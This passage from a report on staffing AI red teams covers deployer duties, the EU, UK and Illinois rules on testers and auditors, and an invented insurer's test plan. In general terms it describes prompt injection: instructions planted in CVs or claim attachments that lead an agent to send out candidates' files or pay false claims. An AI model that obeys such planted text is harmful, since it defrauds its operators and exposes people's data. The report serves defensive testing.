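| Hidden triggers from tampered training data | Can examine the data and the weights | Can test its own fine-tuning data, and ask the developer about the rest | Can only ask |
| How often the model obeys planted instructions | Can measure it across many uses | Can measure it with sample CVs | Can measure it with its own forms and settings |
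| Flaws in the tool's code | Has no access | Can review and repair the code | Can attack the tool if the supplier agrees |
| Which records the tool can reach | Does not know | Knows the standard settings | Can check every account and permission |
| Whether recruiters read emails before approving them | Cannot observe it | Cannot observe it | Can test it with its own staff |

Only the employer, of the three, can test the last two, and it can do so without knowing how the model works. A penetration tester with a list of accounts could check the permissions in the usual way.

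An employer may not know which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were switched on, or whether the model has changed since. It needs this information to use the developer's results, because a success rate published for a version with reduced safeguards may not apply to any system on sale. It could ask its supplier for the same information about the tool it uses. Some laws also give deployers their own duties, whatever the developer has done.

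### Duties that fall between teams

Dividing the work between three organisations does not settle who does the employer's share. Some duties are easy to overlook because no one department naturally owns them. Pentera warns that shared ownership increases the chance of gaps, though its survey did not measure whether companies with shared ownership had more of them.

Testers need an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, because they cannot test a system they don't know about. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* describes security teams trying to protect systems "they didn't design, didn't know about, and can't easily test". None of Pentera's respondents claimed to know about all the AI in their company. In the SANS survey, 63 per cent of practitioners said poor visibility into where AI models are in use was a governance challenge, up from 56 per cent a year earlier.

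Many companies list their AI tools but don't keep the list current. IANS found that 60 per cent of organisations had a register of approved AI tools, but only 23 per cent periodically rechecked their inventory. A register can also miss AI features added to existing software. If a supplier adds a language model to a recruiting tool in an update, the employer may never have approved it as an AI tool. In Acuvity's survey, 18 per cent said that AI features inside other software were their main worry about unapproved AI. The purchasing department knows about the contract, IT knows about the logins and the recruiters know about the new feature, so someone has to put this information together.

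A system may need testing again when the developer updates or replaces the language model, even if the company's own code hasn't changed. Notice of the change may go to the supplier or to the engineer who originally opened the account, and the people who arrange security tests may never see it. Adrian Sanabria, another IANS adviser, recommends that companies automatically red team their own AI systems at every deployment, as programmers already do with tests of their code. That would catch changes the company makes itself, but something else has to start the tests when the developer changes the model.

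None of these surveys shows how many organisations retest after a model update. Pentera found that 80 per cent of companies with quarterly penetration tests were at least somewhat confident in their AI security, compared with 71 per cent of those with annual tests. Although these figures measure confidence rather than security, the timing of tests does matter. If the developer replaces the model a week after an annual test, the new one could run untested for 51 weeks.

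An organisation that buys a language model product may assume that the supplier tested it, while the supplier may consider the buyer's settings the buyer's responsibility. In the SANS survey, 69 per cent of organisations carried out AI-specific assessments of third parties. Yet 47 per cent trusted suppliers to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27 per cent the year before. If the 69 and 47 per cent figures are shares of the same organisations, at least 16 per cent did both.

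Bromiley concludes that an organisation can do both only if its assessment amounts to filling in a form. That is too strong, since a company could examine the supplier of its recruiting tool closely and trust the supplier of its spelling checker. But better suppliers alone can't easily explain the rise in trust, and a questionnaire would not reveal that a planted CV can make the recruiting tool send an email. To test for this, the employer needs the supplier's permission to attack the product, which is easier to get before signing the contract than afterwards. The purchasing department negotiates the contract and may not know that the security team wants this permission included.

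Several parties may be able to fix a flaw that a test finds. Suppose a tester shows that instructions planted in a CV can make the recruiting tool send candidates' files to a stranger. The developer could train the model to resist such instructions better, the supplier could require a recruiter's approval, the IT department could remove the tool's access to email, and the head of recruitment could stop using the tool. Since four parties could act, each has some excuse for waiting, which may partly explain why Cobalt's clients fixed only 38 per cent of their high-risk AI findings. HiddenLayer's figure on conflict over security controls is most relevant here, because each of these repairs is a control.

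Removing the email permission would be the quickest of the four changes, and the IT department could do it without the developer's help. But it would make the tool less useful to recruiters. The security team can recommend the change, but in many companies it could not require another department to make it.

**Stopping the system.** Somebody also needs the authority to switch the tool off if an attack succeeds or a test on the live system goes wrong. In ISACA's poll, 56 per cent did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32 per cent thought it would take an hour or less. KBI.Media reports that 39 per cent did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Some of those organisations presumably had one, but a process that staff have not heard of would be little help to a tester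 who notices on a Friday evening that the recruiting tool is sending real emails. ISACA recommends settling in advance who can halt a system, under what conditions and how fast. The rules of engagement for a test could also record this.

**Accepting the remaining risk.** Prompt injection has no complete fix, so the employer will still face some risk after a good test, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. A tester can estimate how often an attack succeeds and what it would expose. Whether faster recruitment is worth that risk is a business decision that depends on how much risk the organisation is prepared to take overall. Jeff Brown, who also advises for IANS, says the failure to define that overall level is the most common governance gap he and his colleagues see.

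ISACA's respondents most often held the board or executives responsible for serious harm, so it would make sense for someone at that level to accept the larger risks. However, they may not understand those risks well enough. ISACA's *Amid nonstop headlines and hype, what's really happening with AI inside organizations* (2026) reports that only 38 per cent of practitioners were confident in their board's understanding of AI risks. Advice may also not reach them in a useful form. One respondent to the SANS survey said the job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore". If an executive had to sign a short statement of what the recruiting tool could leak, with a review date, the advice would be harder to ignore and the next tester would know whom to ask.

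## Do laws and standards say who must test?

Laws and official codes mostly make an organisation responsible for ensuring that testing happens and let it choose the testers. The main exception is a voluntary European code for developers of the most capable models, which describes suitable testers in some detail. A new Illinois law also sets conditions for outside auditors who examine developers, but these auditors do not have to attack any systems.

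### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market, to test them adversarially. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the Act, the provider must evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests. The wording of this duty does not specify who should carry out the tests, what they should know or whether they may be the provider's own staff.

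The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. CSET notes that the Code is voluntary but thinks it may influence what people expect of developers worldwide. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part on testing. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. It covers models rather than complete systems, although providers should consider the software that others may foreseeably build a model into. The employer with the recruiting tool therefore has no duties under it.

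Under the Code, a team that evaluates a model must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. Any of three "indicative" qualifications can demonstrate one or the other:

- A PhD, peer-reviewed and recognised publications, or equivalent experience in research or engineering, relevant to the systemic risk.
- Having designed or developed a method of evaluating models for that risk, if the method is published and is either peer-reviewed or widely used.
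- Three years of work in a field directly relevant to the risk. If the field is new, equivalent experience counts, either from studying it or from working in a field whose knowledge transfers directly.

"Indicative" suggests these are examples of good evidence, not entry requirements. A penetration tester with three years' experience could meet the third example for the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, and a virologist with a doctorate could meet the first for biological weapons. The virologist would still need colleagues who know how to test a model. None of the three examples includes a certificate, so passing a course in AI red teaming would presumably only help support a claim to equivalent experience.

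Strict academic requirements would have excluded some capable people, such as the community college dropout whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. The Code's alternatives reduce that problem, but they leave the provider to judge what counts as equivalent.

The qualifications relate to systemic risks. The Code specifies four that every provider must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. A model's tendency to obey an instruction in a CV would be relevant only if it contributed to a systemic risk. Much of what could go wrong with the recruiting tool would be too small to count as one.

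The Code is also unusually specific about evaluators' working conditions. They should get the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal calculations and relevant training data. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations, while Irregular described typical rounds of 48 to 72 hours. The two periods are not directly comparable, because the 20 days include designing the tests and analysing the results. But a contractor with three days would have to prepare most of the test beforehand and do much of the analysis afterwards.

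These conditions apply to the full assessment before release, but not to the lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, that providers can run between full assessments.

### When must the evaluators be outsiders?

Providers who follow the Code must use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must know of no other change that would materially increase the risk. A new flagship model will rarely meet these conditions, but a smaller or cheaper version might.

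The earlier model used for comparison can be one that was on the market before the Code was published. The provider must know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but need not show that outsiders ever evaluated it. A provider could therefore release a model without external evaluation by comparing it with an earlier model that was never externally evaluated either.

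The other exception is for a provider that looked for qualified evaluators early enough but failed to appoint any. One acceptable way to search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception could matter because few people have both kinds of knowledge. The experts who led the drafting warn that governments already struggle to recruit from the same small group.

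External evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential information they need to access. These requirements don't cover who pays them or whether they hope for another contract. A provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission, which should make it harder to train the next model to pass the same test.

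The Code treats attacks on the developer's own computers separately. Providers should arrange frequent red teaming of network and physical access, and bug bounties for public-facing systems, to check that thieves cannot steal a model. They need independent security reviews if their own staff lack the expertise. This is familiar work for the penetration testers and cyber red teamers described earlier, but the Code lists no qualifications for it, perhaps because the drafters thought the security profession could already judge its own members.

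CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard linked to the AI Act, covers the cybersecurity of complete AI systems and could affect more organisations. In May 2026 it reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. Publication is planned for January 2027, and the requirements could still change before then.

### The United Kingdom and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, like the EU Code, but it applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

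The UK code assigns most duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. Under the code, a developer is anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, which includes both the company that trained the recruiting tool's model and the supplier that built the tool. The employer is a system operator because it deploys the tool, and a data custodian because it controls the applicants' records. If the employer fine-tuned the model on those records, it would also be a developer.

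The code requires developers to ensure that whatever they release has gone through security testing. It also requires system operators to test a system before they deploy it, with the developers' support, so an employer that follows the code cannot rely entirely on its supplier's test. The code recommends, but does not require, that developers share their findings to help with the employer's own test.

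The UK government recommends that developers and system operators use "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". Because this is only a recommendation, either could use its own programmers and still meet the requirement to test. The wording can also be interpreted in different ways. A penetration tester who knows only websites has skills relevant to the recruiting tool's login page, but not to its model. A tester from the employer's security team is independent of the supplier, but not of the employer.

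The code gives data custodians no direct part in testing. They specify how to protect the data, and developers should verify that the system includes those protections. Somebody responsible for applicants' records at the employer could require that recruiters see only the applications for their own vacancies, and the supplier would check that the tool enforces this restriction.

Several other provisions cover duties for which companies tend to make no department clearly responsible. All three groups shall keep an inventory of their AI assets and how these connect. Developers and system operators shall give a system only the permissions it needs, and shall rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they shall tell the system operators, who shall tell the users. For prompt injection, the employer would then learn about the remaining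 risk before an executive accepts it. The code assigns these duties to organisations, so the employer still decides whether the head of IT or the CISO arranges the test.

The UK government intended the code to become the basis for an international standard. In December 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the trade association techUK, confirms that the standard builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as setting minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain, throughout a system's life.

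A standard can turn a recommendation into a requirement or drop it, so a company that wants to claim compliance with EN 304 223 should check the standard's own clause on testers rather than rely on the wording of the UK code.

### Illinois and its auditors

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires such an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

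The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, places an audit duty on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

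The Act adds little about who tests the models. A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. It could apparently satisfy the disclosure rule by reporting that none did.

The rules for auditors are stricter. A large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This competence requirement does not mention security testing or require the lead auditor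 to have that expertise personally.

Lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after several parties raised concerns. Capitol News Illinois reports that these included Anthropic, Republican senators and the state's emergency management agency. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

The Act does not define a "financial interest". An auditor with shares in a developer clearly has one, but it is less clear whether a company that earns much of its income from testing that developer's models does. Developers may pay auditors, so an ordinary fee can't be enough to disqualify them. A contractor that tested a model and then audited its developer might still be reviewing its own work.

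### How an audit differs from a test

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having outsiders attack every new model for two weeks before release. The testers spend those two weeks trying to get the model to help with a cyberattack. An auditor later checks that the test took place, that it lasted two weeks, and that somebody considered the results before the release, none of which requires prompting the model.

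If the developer had promised two days of testing in its framework, a two-day test would have complied. The Act requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds and the use of recognised standards, but the developer writes the details. A good audit report is therefore evidence that the developer kept its promises, and only indirect evidence that its models resist attack.

An auditor can also find problems that a tester would miss, such as a serious finding that nobody acted on. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make employees and contractors follow the framework. An auditor would have had more reason than a tester attacking the model to ask who confirms that a contractor's test environment has no internet connection, and that question might have exposed the confusion between Anthropic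 and Irregular before any model reached a real organisation.

Auditors and testers also need different access. Auditors in Illinois are entitled to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Someone comparing records with a policy can work under such restrictions, but they would severely hamper a tester, who has to keep the exact prompts and replies so that others can reproduce the attack.

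The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Failing to have an audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, publicity may be a stronger incentive than the penalty.

Two other American initiatives create no legal duty to test. California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, which can help a company find an auditor but does not by itself require it to hire one. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

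### NIST's unfinished profile

NIST is developing a Cyber AI Profile, which relates AI to its existing cybersecurity advice and will eventually give American companies official guidance on securing AI. According to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), a preliminary draft was out by January 2026, with an initial public draft, another workshop and the final version still to come.

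According to the slides, people in the field also told NIST that there was "unclear ownership for managing AI risk" while their companies hurried to adopt AI. They stressed the importance of teams that combine AI and cybersecurity staff, and saw little overlap between the two groups' training. These are impressions from discussions, but they agree with the surveys of deploying organisations. NIST's NICE framework has no work role for testing AI, so it does not settle who should do it either.

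NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models itself. By January 2026 it had completed 14 national security tests of models before their release, under voluntary agreements that give developers access to expert government testers. It had also reported security flaws to three leading American AI companies, all of which fixed them. For some of these flaws, its staff built the full chain of steps an attacker would need, much as a penetration tester would.

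### Which instruments name a kind of expertise?

| Instrument | Who must see that the work is done | Who may do it | Qualifications | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adversarial testing | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Left open | None named | Not required |
| EU Code, model evaluations | The same provider, if it has signed | Staff and external evaluators | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk, with three indicative qualifications | Required for external evaluators, with two exceptions |
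| EU Code, security of the provider's systems | The same provider | Red teams, outside reviewers, bug bounty hunters | None named | Outside reviews if internal expertise is inadequate |
| UK code | Developers and system operators | Left open | Relevant technical skills, as a recommendation | Recommended |
| Illinois Act, audits | Large frontier developer | A third-party auditor | Competence to audit, and experience of engaging experts in frontier model safety | Required, with a ban on financial interests |

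Only the EU Code's rules on model evaluation describe the testers' expertise in detail. The UK code describes it in one phrase, and the AI Act's testing duty names only the organisation responsible. The Illinois Act is specific about auditors but doesn't say whether outsiders must test a model or what they would need to know. In January, NIST's profile was still too incomplete to classify.

The binding rules in the table all apply to developers of very large models. Of these instruments, only the UK code clearly calls for an employer to test a tool it bought, and the code is voluntary. An employer that wants a tester who can attack both the login page and the model will have to put that requirement in the contract.

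## How could one organisation staff a test of one system?

Laws and codes mostly leave the choice of testers to the organisation, so it has to decide whom to ask and for how many days. The insurer in the following example is invented, as are its staff, figures and results.

The insurer sells health and travel cover in Germany, and about a tenth of its customers write in Turkish. Its programmers built a claims assistant on a language model rented from a developer. The assistant reads customers' emails and attachments, looks up policies and can approve payments of up to 500 euros. Larger claims go to a human claims handler with the assistant's recommendation attached. The insurer wants to test the assistant before launch.

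### Eight ways the assistant could fail

| Failure | Best placed to find it | Needed to judge it | Must fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in an attachment gets a false claim paid | Penetration tester who knows language models | Fraud investigator | Lead programmer |
| One customer sees another's data | Penetration tester | Data protection officer | Lead programmer |
| The assistant's account can pay out more than intended | Application security engineer | Head of claims | Payments administrator |
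| An outdated file parser, the program that extracts text from attachments, lets an attacker into the server | Penetration tester | The same penetration tester | Infrastructure engineer |
| The assistant gives a customer wrong medical advice | Physician | The same physician | Product manager |
| The assistant refuses improper requests less often in Turkish than in German | Turkish-speaking claims handler, with a test engineer | The same claims handler | Lead programmer |
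| Claims handlers approve large claims without reading them | Penetration tester with social engineering experience | Head of claims | Claims team manager |
| The logs do not show which email led to a payment | Application security engineer | Fraud investigator | Lead programmer |

Finding a failure and judging it often take different knowledge. The penetration tester can show that a planted instruction got a claim approved, but the fraud investigator knows whether a later check would have stopped the payment. One person can both find and judge a flaw in the parser, because security testers routinely rate such flaws. Recognising wrong medical advice takes a physician, but fixing the problem may take no medical knowledge if the product manager decides that the assistant should stop answering medical questions.

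The 500-euro payment limit might be stated only in the model's instructions, which a planted text could override, while the assistant's account allows payments of 50,000 euros. Or the limit might apply to each payment, so that a claim for 2,000 euros could be paid in four instalments of 500 euros. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang et al., 2025) recommends testing an agent with cases close to its numerical limits and checking that it gives up any temporary permission when a task ends.

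### Twenty-five tester-days

A tester-day means one person testing for six hours. The total leaves out the time the programmers spend on repairs and the time the fraud investigator and other judges spend on the findings. The figures are estimates, and another insurer could reasonably divide the days differently.

| Work, in order | Penetration tester | Security engineer | Test engineer | Turkish-speaking handler | Physician | Total |
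|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope, map the system, build a test copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| Payment permissions and logs | – | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| File parser, logins and customer records | 4 | – | – | – | – | 4 |
| Instructions hidden in attachments | 2 | – | 2 | – | – | 4 |
| Refusals and answers in Turkish | – | – | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Medical advice | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
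| Claims handlers' approvals | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Report | 1 | – | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Retest after repairs | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **11** | **3** | **6** | **3** | **2** | **25** |

The team tests payment permissions first because they determine how much money any later attack could reach. It also tests the parser early, so that the infrastructure engineer can update it while the others keep working. The penetration tester has nine days of work before the retest, so the first round takes about two weeks if the others work in parallel. The insurer should then allow perhaps three weeks for repairs before it sets a launch date.

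On the first morning, the organisation should give the testers the system diagrams, the assistant's instructions and a list of its accounts. An attacker would have to discover these things, but a tester who spent three days discovering them would use up about an eighth of the budget. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from a non-profit foundation for software security, likewise suggests giving testers some inside knowledge when a model is deeply embedded in a company's processes.

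The penetration tester could write 12 attachments in two days, each with a different kind of planted instruction. The test engineer would then submit each one 300 times. At 20 seconds a run, the 3,600 runs would take 20 hours of computer time, most of it overnight. Nobody has to read the replies, because a test ledger records whether the assistant approved the claim. If an attachment fails all 300 times, its success rate is probably below 1 per cent, although a different attachment might succeed more often. OWASP also recommends repeating attacks, citing the example of a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts.

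Even at 1 per cent, a fraudster who sent 1,000 such claims would collect about ten payments, or up to 5,000 euros, so the insurer should also cap the assistant's total daily payments.

For the Turkish test, the claims handler writes 30 improper requests, such as one for another customer's address. The requests match 30 German ones in meaning but sound like a Turkish-speaking customer, not a translation. The test engineer runs each version ten times, which gives 300 replies in each language. At one minute per reply, the handler and the engineer each spend five hours reading.

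The handler should ask some ordinary questions too. OWASP describes a test in which a carmaker's Japanese chatbot was asked in English about the legal blood alcohol limit and answered with the law of English-speaking countries. The claims assistant could make a similar mistake and give a Turkish-speaking customer in Germany a deadline from Turkish law.

The physician can read about 120 answers in a day, at three minutes each. If none is dangerous and the answers are a fair sample, the true rate of dangerous answers is probably below 2.5 per cent. With 1,000 medical questions a month, that could still mean as many as 25 dangerous answers, so even a clean result would be a poor reason to let the assistant give medical advice. The product manager could instead have the assistant pass medical questions to a person, and the physician would then use her retest day to check that it does.

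To test the claims handlers' approvals, the penetration tester adds 20 invented claims to the test copy, each with a confident recommendation to pay. Some of the claims are plainly false. The handlers process them as part of a trial of the new software. They will probably read more carefully than on a busy workday, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

### Rules of engagement

AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), published by the Japanese AI Safety Institute, advises testers to settle in advance whom they will tell if something goes wrong. The insurer's agreement could contain these rules:

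- Testers attack a copy of the system that contains invented customers and cannot move money. The security engineer compares its accounts and settings with those of the live system, because results from a copy can mislead if the two differ.
- The copy has no internet connection except to the rented model. Somebody tries to reach an outside address before the test starts.
- The insurer checks that the model developer's terms allow the test and its 3,600 runs. Nobody tries to overload the developer's servers.
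- Testers stop at once if they see a real customer's record, a real payment or an email leaving the copy. They then telephone the CISO, who decides whether to continue.
- Testers report a critical flaw the same day, without waiting for the report.
- The hired penetration tester keeps the findings confidential and does not subcontract the work.
- The head of claims agrees to the exercise with the handlers, and the report does not name individuals.

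AISI Japan suggests that testers may ask colleagues to switch off some security alerts, since an attack on this scale produces many. But the insurer also wants to know whether it could detect a fraud from its logs. It could leave the alerts on and tell one person in the monitoring team about the test, so that nobody calls the police.

### Who answers for the test, and who accepts the rest?

The CISO is accountable for the test. She appoints the testers, controls their budget, can stop the work and must explain any part of the plan that was not carried out. Other people fix the flaws, and she receives a report that lists one responsible person and one date for each repair.

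The chief operating officer decides whether to accept the remaining flaws, because a leak of customers' data would hurt the whole company. The head of claims knows the business but should not make this decision, because she wants the assistant to shorten her queues. Suppose one attachment still succeeds in 3 of 300 tries after the repairs, and the assistant can now pay out at most 2,000 euros a day. The chief operating officer could sign a statement of those two facts that expires after six months or when the model changes. If he will not sign, the insurer can postpone the launch or lower the payment limit to zero, so that a handler approves every claim.

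AISI Japan divides the duties in a similar way. It wants the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for developing and providing the system, and makes that manager responsible for repairs. The one weakness is that the same manager also allocates the budget and assigns the staff. A tester can hardly be independent of someone who decides how many days the test will last, so the CISO funds the test in the insurer's plan.

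### When to test again

AISI Japan lists changes to a model's parameters, its system instructions and its security measures among the reasons for another test. For the insurer, the triggers could look like this:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer updates or replaces the model | Hidden instructions, Turkish requests and medical questions |
| Programmers change the assistant's instructions or filters | The same three |
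| The insurer raises the payment limit or connects another tool | Permissions, logs and hidden instructions, with some new attacks |
| The assistant starts to accept a new type of file, or the parser changes | File parser and hidden instructions |
| The insurer adds a language | The Turkish test, with a speaker of that language |
| A fraud succeeds, or somebody publishes a new kind of attack | Whatever the attack involved |
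| Twelve months pass without any of these | The whole plan |

Notices of model updates should go to the CISO as well as to the programmers, or the first trigger may never work. The repeat tests cost less than the originals because the attachments and requests already exist. OWASP's newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* recommends adding successful attacks to the automatic tests that run whenever programmers change the software, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual. The insurer could do this with its 12 attachments, although old attacks alone won't reveal a new weakness.

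### One penetration tester and one programmer

A smaller insurer with the same assistant might have only a hired penetration tester and the programmer who built the system. The most urgent work would take eight person-days, six for the tester and two for the programmer. Each first spends one day on both the scope and the test copy. The tester then spends one day on permissions and logs and two on the parser, logins and customer records. Both spend a day on hidden instructions, and the tester spends a last day on a short report and a retest.

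With one day to write attacks, the tester might produce six attachments. If the programmer runs each one 100 times without a success, the upper limit on an attachment's success rate is about 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Medical advice, Turkish and the handlers' habits go untested. The firm could compensate by sending medical questions and all emails in Turkish to a person, and by letting the assistant recommend payments but not approve them. The tester should still spend an hour trying to get around these restrictions, for example with a German email that has a Turkish attachment. The restriction on payments also has a drawback, because every payment then depends on the handlers, and nobody has tested how carefully they read the assistant's recommendations.

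The programmer can save the tester a lot of time by explaining how the system works, but he should not decide whether an attack succeeded or how much it matters. He may also share the assumptions that caused a flaw. In a firm this small, the head of claims could be accountable for the test and the managing director could accept the remaining risk.

### What the published guides recommend

The guides broadly support a mixed team. For a first exercise, OWASP recommends AI engineers, cybersecurity experts and, if possible, specialists in ethics or compliance. For an established team it lists seven competencies:

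- how generative AI systems are built and deployed
- attacks on machine learning
- prompt writing and model behaviour
- security and penetration testing
- social science and ethics
- risk assessment and threat modelling
- technical writing

At a minimum, AISI Japan wants a test team to include someone who plans and conducts the attacks, as well as experts on the system and on its subject. For healthcare, it gives doctors, pharmacists, nurses and medical lawyers as examples of subject experts.

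The insurer's plan doesn't cover everything on OWASP's list, because nobody on the team knows social science. OWASP cites research by Hofmann and co-authors in which models made markedly different employment recommendations depending on whether a text was in Standard American English or African American English. The claims assistant might likewise be less likely to pay a claim written in clumsy German. A test engineer could check this by submitting the same claims in several styles, which would take perhaps two more days. If the insurer doesn't pay for those days, the scope should list unequal treatment as untested.

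Huang's guide assumes a narrower team of experts, internal or external, dedicated to red teaming. It is written mainly for experienced red teamers, penetration testers and developers of agents. Its twelve threat categories cover five of the insurer's eight failures: planted instructions, leaks between sessions, excessive permissions, missing human checks and poor logs. An outdated parser might fall under the category for external libraries, but the guide excludes ordinary application security testing. It also excludes wider ethical and social effects, and does not include physicians or linguists among its intended readers. The insurer could use Huang's categories to plan most of the attacks on the assistant, but not to decide whom to invite to the test.

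All three guides separate testing from repair. OWASP says repairs typically fall to the defenders, AISI Japan assigns them to the manager responsible for the system, and Huang treats them as a separate subject. OWASP and AISI Japan both advise bringing in outside experts depending on the risk.

The guides' agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because they mostly offer professional judgment. OWASP's advice on team composition and AISI Japan's chapter on roles contain no head counts or tester-days, and Huang assumes an expert team without arguing for it. OWASP supports its case for a diverse team by quoting NIST, which says that the quality of red teaming is related to the team's background and expertise. It also describes the practices of five unnamed organisations, several of which combine different kinds of expertise. These examples show that a mixed team is workable, but not that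 it finds more than a team of penetration testers given the same number of days.

AISI Japan has a little more practical experience, since it revised its guide after trying the method on a language model system that retrieves documents. One trial can show whether the steps are practical, but not which team members were worth their cost. Past exercises are also hard to use to judge this. Carnegie Mellon University found that teams ranged from subject experts to random samples of the community, and that their time, access and computing power varied with the type of team. If the experts found more problems, the reason might be that they had more time.
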